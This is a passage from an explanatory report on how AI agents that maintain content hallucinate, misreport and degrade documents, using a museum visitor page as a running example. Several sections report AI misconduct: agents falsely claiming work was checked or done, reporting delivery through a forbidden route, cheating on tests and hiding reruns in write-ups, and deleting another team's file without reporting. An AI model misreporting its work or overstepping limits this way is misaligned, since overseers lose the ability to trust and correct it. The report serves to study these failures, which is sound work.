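| The goal is impossible | 59.3% | 45.7% | 41.2% | 41.4% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 34.8% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
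| The history contains repeated actions | 34.5% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| The history contains actions that failed | 31.1% | 18.5% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| A pop-up appears | 0.0% | 15.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 33.9% | 29.0% | 30.8% | 32.4% |

Every model did worst on impossible goals except Qwen2.5-32B, which did worst when an earlier action hadn't had the expected effect. Across the situations, agents often made up whatever was missing, such as a button or a colleague's reply. Zhang and colleagues suspect this habit comes from training on open-ended conversation, which encourages a model to fill gaps with guesses. In one run, a simulated executive asked how long some code repositories would be offline. The agent had no information but replied that it would be one to two weeks. The executive was about to base a decision on this answer, which might have passed for a helpful guess in a chat.

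Zhang and colleagues picked moments where agents tend to fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. The judge, o4-mini, agreed with human labels on 75.6% of 160 samples, so the order of models a few points apart is uncertain. And because the test stops after one action, it can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake on the next. The snapshots do show that models often act against evidence already in their input, a problem that better searching would not fix.

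### One failed run, step by step

Suppose a staff notice at the museum reads, "The car park next door has put its prices up, please update the visitor page," but gives no figure. The agent searches for the car park's current prices, and the search times out.

Nothing is false so far, because the harness has accurately reported that there is no result. The agent could try again, or leave the page unchanged and flag the notice for the editor.

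Instead the model plans to enter "€4 an hour", a figure that its training makes likely. This is the first error, because the plan treats the price as known, although no observation contains it. The error becomes an action when the model passes "€4" to the editing tool. Lin and colleagues would classify this as a tool-calling error, specifically an invented argument. But the software accepts the call because the tool exists, the argument has the right name, and a price is the right kind of value. The website then confirms the edit, as it would for any price.

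Finally, the agent writes in its log, "Checked the current tariff and updated the visitor page." It did update the page, but the claim that it checked the tariff contradicts its own trajectory and is therefore unfaithful to the interaction history. Even if the car park does charge €4 and the page is correct by luck, the log is still false, and an editor who reads it will have no reason to check the price.

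If the search had instead worked but the website had refused the edit because of an expired password, the same log entry would have been right about the search but wrong about the edit. Visitors would still see the old price while the editor believed the page was up to date.

### Invented names and invented values

Researchers can count calls to things that don't exist fairly reliably, because the software rejects them. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, went through 4,398 runs of a coding agent, a system that reads and edits software. They treat a call $a$ as hallucinated if anything it takes for granted is false in the current state $s$ of the workspace. In symbols, the set

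$$H(a,s)=\{p\in\phi(a): \psi(p,s)=\text{false}\}$$

is not empty, where $\phi(a)$ holds the call's assumptions and $\psi$ checks one of them. An assumption might be that a file exists or that a module contains a certain function.

Shan and colleagues confirmed 9,595 such calls, about 8% of the total. Wrong files, paths and folders accounted for 43%, missing modules or functions for 42%, and calls that broke the tool's required format for 13%. At least one occurred in 43.9% of runs, but this probably overstates the everyday rate because they had selected far more failed runs than successful ones. Among the successful runs, the rate was 32.3%.

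Many of these errors take little work to fix. The software returns an error message, and agents that recovered did so in a median of three steps. In 30.3% of the episodes that Shan and colleagues traced, however, the agent never retried the failed step and went on to fail the task. Precise feedback helped a great deal. When a checking program told the agent exactly which assumption was false before the call ran, the agent corrected it about 95% of the time. This supports the case for tools, at least for facts that a program can look up.

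A tool will usually return an error if an agent gives it an invented file name, but it may accept an invented price for a car park and confirm the update. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts argument names that the tool doesn't define separately from bad values under valid names. It also counts choosing a real but unsuitable tool as a hallucination. When no tool fits the request, it counts a response as correct only if the agent calls no tool.

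*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models when the tool they need is missing. It builds queries around 296 tools and withholds the one each query needs. In one version, the model gets no tools and has to answer a question such as what time it is in a particular village. In the other, it gets an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The paper concludes that improving a model's reasoning makes it hallucinate tools more. A museum's agent would face the same conditions on any night when the connection to the ticketing system was down and its saved instruction still required it to consult that system.

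### Work reported as done

A false report is worse than a wrong action in one respect, because it removes the reason to look for the error. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured such reports in a simulated customer-service test, where a database records outcomes such as whether a refund went through. Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. In their closing messages, they claimed success in 36% of these failures, admitted failure in 44%, and were ambiguous in the rest. They falsely claimed success in about 6% of all runs.

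GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Longer reasoning did not prevent these false claims in the Qwen model, which tended to argue in its reasoning traces that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The setting seems to matter at least as much. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and change things. Advani warns that the telecom result comes from a single domain with 15 false claims, so other differences may explain the gap. If the customer's involvement does explain it, the risk is greater in unattended maintenance, where no customer can report that a change failed. The agent can partly compensate by fetching the page again after an edit, as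 the museum agent did with the Thursday hours. This would reveal a failed edit but not a made-up price.

Reports from real work are often wrong in subtler ways. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from actual sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. The agents had seldom invented the whole job. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place and the developer's request was still open. Another announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. A third reported "All clean" after filtering a checking tool's output down to the line confirming that the check ran.

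Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Much smaller shares of the claims misdescribed a measurement or check, credited work to the wrong object or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. The sample leans towards errors that users notice, such as a program that still crashes, rather than ones that are easier to miss, such as a miscounted list. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve each challenged claim. Entries in a content agent's overnight log go unchallenged unless someone reads and checks them.

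*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported and puts 10.3% of them under misreported actions. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that one of them had no working update.

### Mistakes and deliberate shortcuts

A false report can be a mistake, or it can cover a shortcut the agent took knowingly, and the two may read the same. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found agents in a test of physical tasks that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report just to end the task, and the test could not show which.

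Training can fail to discourage false reports of either kind. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), the agent had to deliver audio clips and report accurately on the delivery. In two runs it tried a route it had no permission to use, and the tool rejected the attempt. The agent apologised for the error in one run, but in the other it said it had delivered the clips by that route. The automatic grader checked only the final state, so both runs earned full reward, and training on that reward would give the truthful reply no advantage.

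Testers can identify shortcuts without guessing at an agent's intentions if they write down the rules first. Britain's AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A second model reads the full trajectory and flags violations. It may miss some, so the institute treats the counts as lower bounds. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When testers asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a weak check.

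Sometimes an agent's transcript includes reasoning that shows what the model had taken into account. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better method for training models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement that a recent human method had brought, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. The transcripts show that both had recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own.

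Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also note that the write-ups' descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue, but were misleading because they left out that the methods did little or already existed. A safeguard that checks a report sentence by sentence may miss such omissions. For example, a content agent could repeat a search until one result agreed with its draft and then log, accurately, that it had found a source.

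A model's apparent ability can depend on how testers score its attempts to cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, the safety document published with the model, that the model sometimes cheats.

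Newer models differ widely in this respect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its rate. Faisal also describes a case that could easily occur in content maintenance. An agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

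A low cheating rate doesn't rule out mistaken reports. Publishing the €4 parking charge would probably not count as cheating in a test like the AI Security Institute's, because nothing in the agent's instructions forbade it. If the museum added a rule against publishing any figure without a source, the same edit would break it, and a reviewer could detect this from the trajectory without knowing what the car park charges.

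## Claims and citations taken from sources the agent finds

Suppose the museum lets the agent publish a figure only with a link to its source. To publish a parking charge such as "€4", the agent has to find it on the web and cite the page it came from. But the linked page may not exist, may not give the charge, or may give the wrong one.

### From a search to a cited sentence

The agent first turns the staff notice into a search query, such as "museum parking prices". The search software returns titles and short extracts, which the agent uses to choose two pages to read. The car park operator's page lists prices of €4 an hour on weekdays and €6 at weekends. A travel blog from 2022 mentions a free first hour for anyone with a museum ticket.

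The agent writes a one-line note on each page: "€4 an hour" and "first hour free with museum ticket". It combines the notes into "Parking next door costs €4 an hour, and the first hour is free with a museum ticket", and cites the operator's page. This is wrong on Sundays, when a visiting family pays €6 from the first minute.

Nearly every handover in this run lost or distorted information. The query left out "next door", so the results could have included a different car park. The first summary omitted "on weekdays", and the second omitted the blog's date. Combining the notes put an old offer next to a current price, and the citation then attributed both to the operator. An editor who opens the link will find "€4" on the page and may well stop there, so the citation can make an unsupported sentence look checked.

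An assistant with web search goes through the same steps. Researchers have mostly tested these steps on *deep research agents*, which search repeatedly and write a long, cited report for the person who requested it. Deep research agents don't maintain published pages, but a content agent that searches the web has to gather evidence in much the same way.

### Which agent made the mistake

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several agents. A searcher condenses the retrieved pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator coordinates the others and assembles the report.

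The method compares a sentence with the material the agent received, not with the original web pages. A judging model, GPT-5 mini, first looks for passages in the input that fully support the sentence. If it finds them, it checks the citations. Each faulty sentence gets one of four labels.

| Error type | What the agent did | Example at the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its input doesn't fully support | The notes give €4 for weekdays, and the agent writes €4 for every day |
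| Uncited input reliance | Relied on input that had no citation | It repeats an unsourced line about a free first hour |
| Uncited output | Used cited input but gave no citation | It gives the price without the link in its notes |
| Insufficient citations | Left out some of the citations it needed | It combines facts from two pages and links to one |

The judge's label matched the label people had settled on for 76% of 50 test sentences, so small differences between agents mean little, but large ones are still informative. Agents that summarised a single document did best. MS-Agent's searcher made mistakes in 0.9% of its sampled sentences, and TrajectoryKit's made mistakes in 14.9%, though it runs on a smaller model. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the documents returned for a query together and made mistakes in 62.0%. When it copied extracts from one document instead, only 3.8% of the extracts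 were faulty, usually because they had lost some necessary context. The systems also use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap, but the results suggest that an agent should read one page at a time for as long as it can.

Hirsch and colleagues then worked backwards from the faulty sentences in the final reports. In AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of these errors to the orchestrator. Yet only 30.9% of the orchestrator's sampled sentences had contained mistakes, compared with 70.8% of the researcher's. Many of the researcher's bad sentences evidently never reached the report. The tracing method also raises the orchestrator's share, because it starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first agent whose output fails the test. If the orchestrator and an earlier agent both got a sentence wrong, the error is counted as the orchestrator's.

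Hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's own sampled mistakes (30% of the final-report errors traced to it). The rest were citation errors, which are less serious for a reader because a sentence with a missing link can still be right. TrajectoryKit was much worse, with hallucinations making up 95% of the errors in its final reports. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached a made-up, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

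Some false claims survived because the later agents were faithful to their input. In one chain, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator passed it on accurately. In another, the orchestrator restated a researcher's made-up claim in more general terms and kept the citations. Checking only the last step against its input would miss the searcher's made-up claim.

One remedy is to shorten the chain. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

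### Evidence the agent retrieves but doesn't use

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited each agent's whole trajectory. They ran their 100-task benchmark, DeepHalluBench, on deep research products from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. Most of these products don't provide a structured log, so the researchers reconstructed the plans, searches and summaries from what each product displayed. They then split each run into individual actions and claims.

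Zhan and colleagues counted a claim as *fabricated* if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it. Fabrication rates ranged from 9.8% of claims for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. They counted a claim as *misattributed* if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did, as with the free hour of parking. Misattribution rates ranged from 7.5% for OpenAI to 21.4% for Salesforce, which fabricated less than most. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose 75 of the tasks on which two other agents had received high hallucination scores.

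OpenAI's agent also left 4.2% of the user's conditions unaddressed, and Salesforce's left 28.5%. For the museum, a neglected condition might be an instruction to use only the operator's own prices. The agent could then have a supporting page for every claim in its sentence and still not have followed the instruction.

The findings most relevant to maintenance are that the agents relied heavily on pages retrieved early in a run, even when later pages were more relevant, and that they favoured repeated information. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and found that, among the most relevant quarter of groups in each run, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, although the two were almost equally relevant. New information often appears on only a few pages at first. If the car park raised its price last week, the new figure may be on one page and the old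 figure on dozens, so favouring repetition would make the agent less likely to update the price.

Early mistakes may matter more than late ones. For the Google and OpenAI products, more than 57% of the errors that seemed to lead to others occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues inferred many of these links between errors because one false claim implied another, but both claims could have come from the same misreading. Their stricter count, which covers only planned actions that rest on an earlier hallucination, gave a rate between 0.2% and 1.8%.

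### Dead links, invented links and pages that don't support the claim

A *dead link* leads to a page that used to exist. The page may have supported the claim, but readers can no longer check. An *invented link* is an address that the model made up, so there was never a page behind it. Other links work but lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Software can detect most dead and invented links by requesting the address, but finding an unsupportive page requires comparing its text with the claim.

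Invented references have already caused trouble for people using assistants. In 2023, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often cited URLs fail. They requested every URL cited in answers to 100 research questions and looked up the ones that didn't work in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a failed URL as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none.

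| System | Links | Not working | No archived copy (invented) | Archived copy (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
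| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Gemini's deep research mode cited about 113 web addresses per question. On average, about 21 of them didn't work, including 15 that were apparently invented.

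Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a single query with search. This doesn't show that longer research causes agents to invent more links, because Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, though they couldn't inspect its design.

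The archive is incomplete, so some links in the "invented" column may be real pages that nobody archived. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative overall, partly because they didn't count pages that blocked their software as failures. But missing archive copies can only raise the invented share, so I would read that column as approximate rather than as a minimum.

All of these models are now old, but somewhat newer ones did no better on a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields. On that set, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's didn't work. Claude's rate varied widely by subject, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

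Links also break after publication. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. A content agent that rereads its own pages will keep finding broken references, including some it once checked. Replacing a broken address is fairly easy to automate, but the agent also must not delete a correct sentence just because its source has gone offline.

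### Guessing when the evidence is missing

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether agents decline to answer when the evidence doesn't exist. They made 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail, such as a date, in solvable ones so that no answer could meet all the conditions. The agents also got 25 answerable questions. Each agent had two attempts at every question and needed to get only one right.

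| System | Answerable questions correct | No-answer questions correctly rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 36% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Salesforce's overall score is the highest, but a program that replied "no answer" to everything would have scored 50%. Gemini had the opposite problem and correctly rejected none of the impossible questions. On a museum page, an agent like Salesforce's would leave the old parking charge in place, while one like Gemini's might replace it with a made-up figure. The first error is less serious, provided the agent tells the editor it found no answer.

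When a search finds nothing, the model still has what it learned in training. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how models behave at the limits of that knowledge, using factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The models have no search tools or documents, so the results don't measure how well an agent reads its sources.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, the rate is

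$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is thus a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. In November 2026, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Google's models had much lower rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

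Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. The rate applies only to the 300 questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gives 177 wrong answers. A model that answers 400 correctly and has a rate of 30% gives 180. A low rate shows that a model tends to decline to answer when it doesn't know, which a small model can also do. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, at 8%.

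The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is lower at medium effort (4%) than at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more, because the September figures come from an earlier set of questions, and the October revision removed the ones that had become too easy.

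Scoring can encourage models to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that most leaderboards rank models by accuracy alone, so a wrong answer scores no lower than admitting ignorance, and a guess is sometimes right. Models can respond to uncertainty very differently. On one set of factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for o4-mini.

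Access to search changes the error rate, at least when the search works. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking and 12.9% from GPT-4o, both older models, were incorrect when the models could browse the web. These are shares of all the claims in everyday answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 59%. For a content agent, the benchmark is most informative about what happens when a search times out or finds nothing, and the model must either leave a gap or fill it.

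### False pages, faithfully repeated

So far the sources have been true, apart from going out of date. Now suppose someone has put up a page that looks like the car park's and falsely gives the price as €2 an hour. The agent finds it, reads it correctly, keeps every qualification and links to it. The sentence on the museum's page is then faithful to its source but factually wrong, like the misheard closing time, and an agent that was better at reading sources would make the same error.

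The tests above can't detect planted content. Hirsch and colleagues' method takes each agent's input as given, and Zhan and colleagues treat the search engine as external and don't judge its results. Both could give a report based entirely on planted pages a perfect score for supported claims and correct citations. The preference for repeated evidence might help whoever planted the pages, since posting the same false price on several sites would produce a larger group of matching passages. Zhan and colleagues didn't test that.

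To catch the false price, the agent needs information from outside the page, such as the operator's verified address or a second source that got the price independently. Counting links isn't enough, because the sites may have copied the price from the same place. If three travel sites took the €2 price from the same fake page, citing all three doesn't confirm it.

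## Repeated rewriting of an existing document

An agent that has found the right parking charge still has to put it into an existing page. Unlike a new page, which only has to be correct, a revision must also leave everything else as it was, including details the agent has no source for. The museum's visitor page might hold 200 details, from ticket prices to the width of the lift door. If the car park raises its charge from €4 to €5, the agent should change the parking charge and leave the other 199 details alone.

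### Regenerating a page or editing a passage

Suppose an agent needs to update one of 200 details on a page. In a full regeneration, the model receives the old page and the new information and writes out the whole page again, including the 199 details that shouldn't change. A model that copied each of those correctly 99.9% of the time would still damage at least one in about 18% of rewrites, assuming independent errors. In a targeted edit, the model outputs only the old passage and its replacement. Ordinary software finds the passage, swaps it and copies the rest of the page unchanged, so a bad replacement can't alter details elsewhere on the page.

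*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on outdated summaries. A small Llama model summarised the first half of a conversation or of a series of news updates, and each method then received the full text. For the targeted repair, a detector scored each word of the summary for how likely it was to need changing. The software blanked out the highest-scoring words, and another model filled the gaps. In the table below, faithfulness is an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the summary, and the amount changed runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

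| | Conversations: faithfulness | Conversations: amount changed | News: faithfulness | News: amount changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated summary | 0.851 | – | 0.543 | – |
| Targeted repair | 0.879 | 0.09 | 0.690 | 0.31 |
| Full regeneration | 0.826 | 0.77 | 0.860 | 0.87 |

For conversations, the regenerated summaries were less faithful than the outdated ones they replaced. The two methods used different models, which could explain part of the gap. But a Llama model that filled the same blanks scored 0.862, so restricting the edit seems to have helped by itself. Leaving good summaries alone also helped. Repairing only the quarter of summaries that the detector ranked as most suspect gave 0.879, while repairing all of them gave 0.858.

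The news results were the opposite, because later updates often overturned several facts at once. In one example, the number of battery fires, their locations and the death toll all changed. The news events were synthetic, and Zou and colleagues used the same faithfulness score to select them, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The pattern still makes sense, since a targeted edit is enough to report a new parking charge, but a move to a new building probably requires a new page.

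Small edits are sometimes only slightly better than full rewrites. In *MemMend* (2026), a system that revises answers to questions about stored memories, local edits beat whole-answer rewriting by 0.8 points on a measure of word overlap, with no clear difference in judged quality.

Regenerating a page can also erase edits that other people have made in the meantime, which programmers call a *lost update*. If the web editor adds a notice about a closed cloakroom after the agent has fetched its copy of the page, the notice disappears when the agent publishes its regenerated version.

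In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on academic documents, deliberately altering the files or the draft edits before the final save. Models that replaced whole files safely completed 8 of 179 tasks. Models that used exact patches safely completed 46 of 180, but they let 132 of the inserted faults into the saved documents, so keeping an edit small does not make it safe. A system that also limited what the agent could change, and rejected edits based on an outdated copy, completed 161 of 180 tasks and let none of the faults through.

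A full rewrite also makes errors harder to spot. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one claim in a passage, such as one about how often something happens, and had four models judge whether the passage still meant the same thing. The models wrongly approved the altered sentence 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change.

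A targeted edit can also be too narrow, as when the agent corrects the visitor page but not the page for school groups. A change in one section can also make cross-references and dependent sections wrong, and *LEDGER* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,900 editing tasks built around this problem. *DocOps* (2026) found that some agents editing office files completed a local edit but damaged formulas, styles or bookmarks.

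### Edits beyond the request

Models often change more than the task requires. Early evidence comes from *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 on passages that Wikipedia editors had revised for breaking the site's neutrality policy. Told to make minimal changes, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but it also made many changes that they hadn't, often to grammar or style. It added more words than it cut, whereas the editors mostly cut.

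Paid raters who didn't know which version was which tended to prefer GPT-4's: 70% found it more neutral and 61% found it more fluent. So readers may well like the extra changes, but they make more work for whoever has to check them, because each added phrase is another possible hallucination.

Excess editing is easiest to measure in program code, where researchers can plant a bug and know the smallest possible fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python functions. Half the bugs needed a change to a single token, meaning one word or symbol of code. If $C$ is the faulty function, $G$ the minimal fix and $M$ the model's version, the excess is

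$$E(M)=d(M,C)-d(G,C),$$

where $d$ is the share of tokens that differ between two versions, roughly speaking. A score of 0 means that the model changed no more than necessary.

In one case, correcting a single line would have passed all the tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Reviewers blindly assessed 100 fixes with high excess editing and found unnecessary changes in about 82% of those they could decide on. Models with high repair rates didn't always make small edits. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess editing was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

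When Zhu and colleagues added the instruction "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 points. More reasoning didn't reliably have the same effect. Such instructions may be less effective at protecting prose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning of student essays more than human revisers did, even when instructed to make minimal edits.

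Some unrequested changes are very small. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how rewording affects the certainty of a claim. In its opening example, a radiology report gives a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase presents it as the explanation. An agent could make the same error on a museum page by changing "the lift may be out of service on Mondays" to "the lift is out of service on Mondays".

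Belem and colleagues tested five models, most of which were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. They also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the shift in scientific findings happened in the first rewrite, but the shift in radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. A content agent's rates would probably be lower, because paraphrasing requires new wording and half the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained words such as "suggests".

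Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which removed the bias from the average but left individual sentences wrong. A targeted edit avoids these errors in every sentence that the model doesn't output.

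### The DELEGATE-52 benchmark

Most editing tests measure a single change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, published in April 2026 by Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville, introduced a benchmark that measures the effects of many changes. It has 310 work environments across 52 domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and weaving patterns. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, typically five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

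Grading an edit usually requires a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided writing thousands of correct answers by making every edit reversible. In one task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it is told to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. The two edits form a *round trip*. A perfect model would end each round trip with the original document, so the researchers could run many in a row.

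The score after $k$ edits, or "interactions", is

$$\text{RS@}k(s)=\text{sim}(s,\hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k/2$ round trips, and $\text{sim}$ is their similarity from 0 to 1, reported below as a percentage. Each domain has its own program for calculating this. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g costs a lot.

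Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips each. These are the scores for seven of them:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

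The top three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test may not predict how well a model handles a long series of edits.

Results varied greatly by domain. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most models (17 of 19) met it. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose, which suggests a higher risk of errors for a visitor page.

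A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified 93.8% as at least partly carried out, but in 16.7% of cases the models had completed only part of the task. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Tools, document length and types of damage

In the main test, the models received the files as text and wrote new versions directly. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models a simple harness with commands to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. All four scored lower with the harness, by an average of 6 points after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT 4.1 fell from 49.5 to 40.4.

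This doesn't show that targeted editing fails, because the harness had no command for replacing a single passage. A model could make a small edit only by writing a program to do it. All four models wrote out files more often than they ran code. GPT 5.4, the best of them, used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT 4.1.

Scores fell further on longer documents. In a separate test across five domains, GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Irrelevant files also had a larger effect after more round trips. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten.

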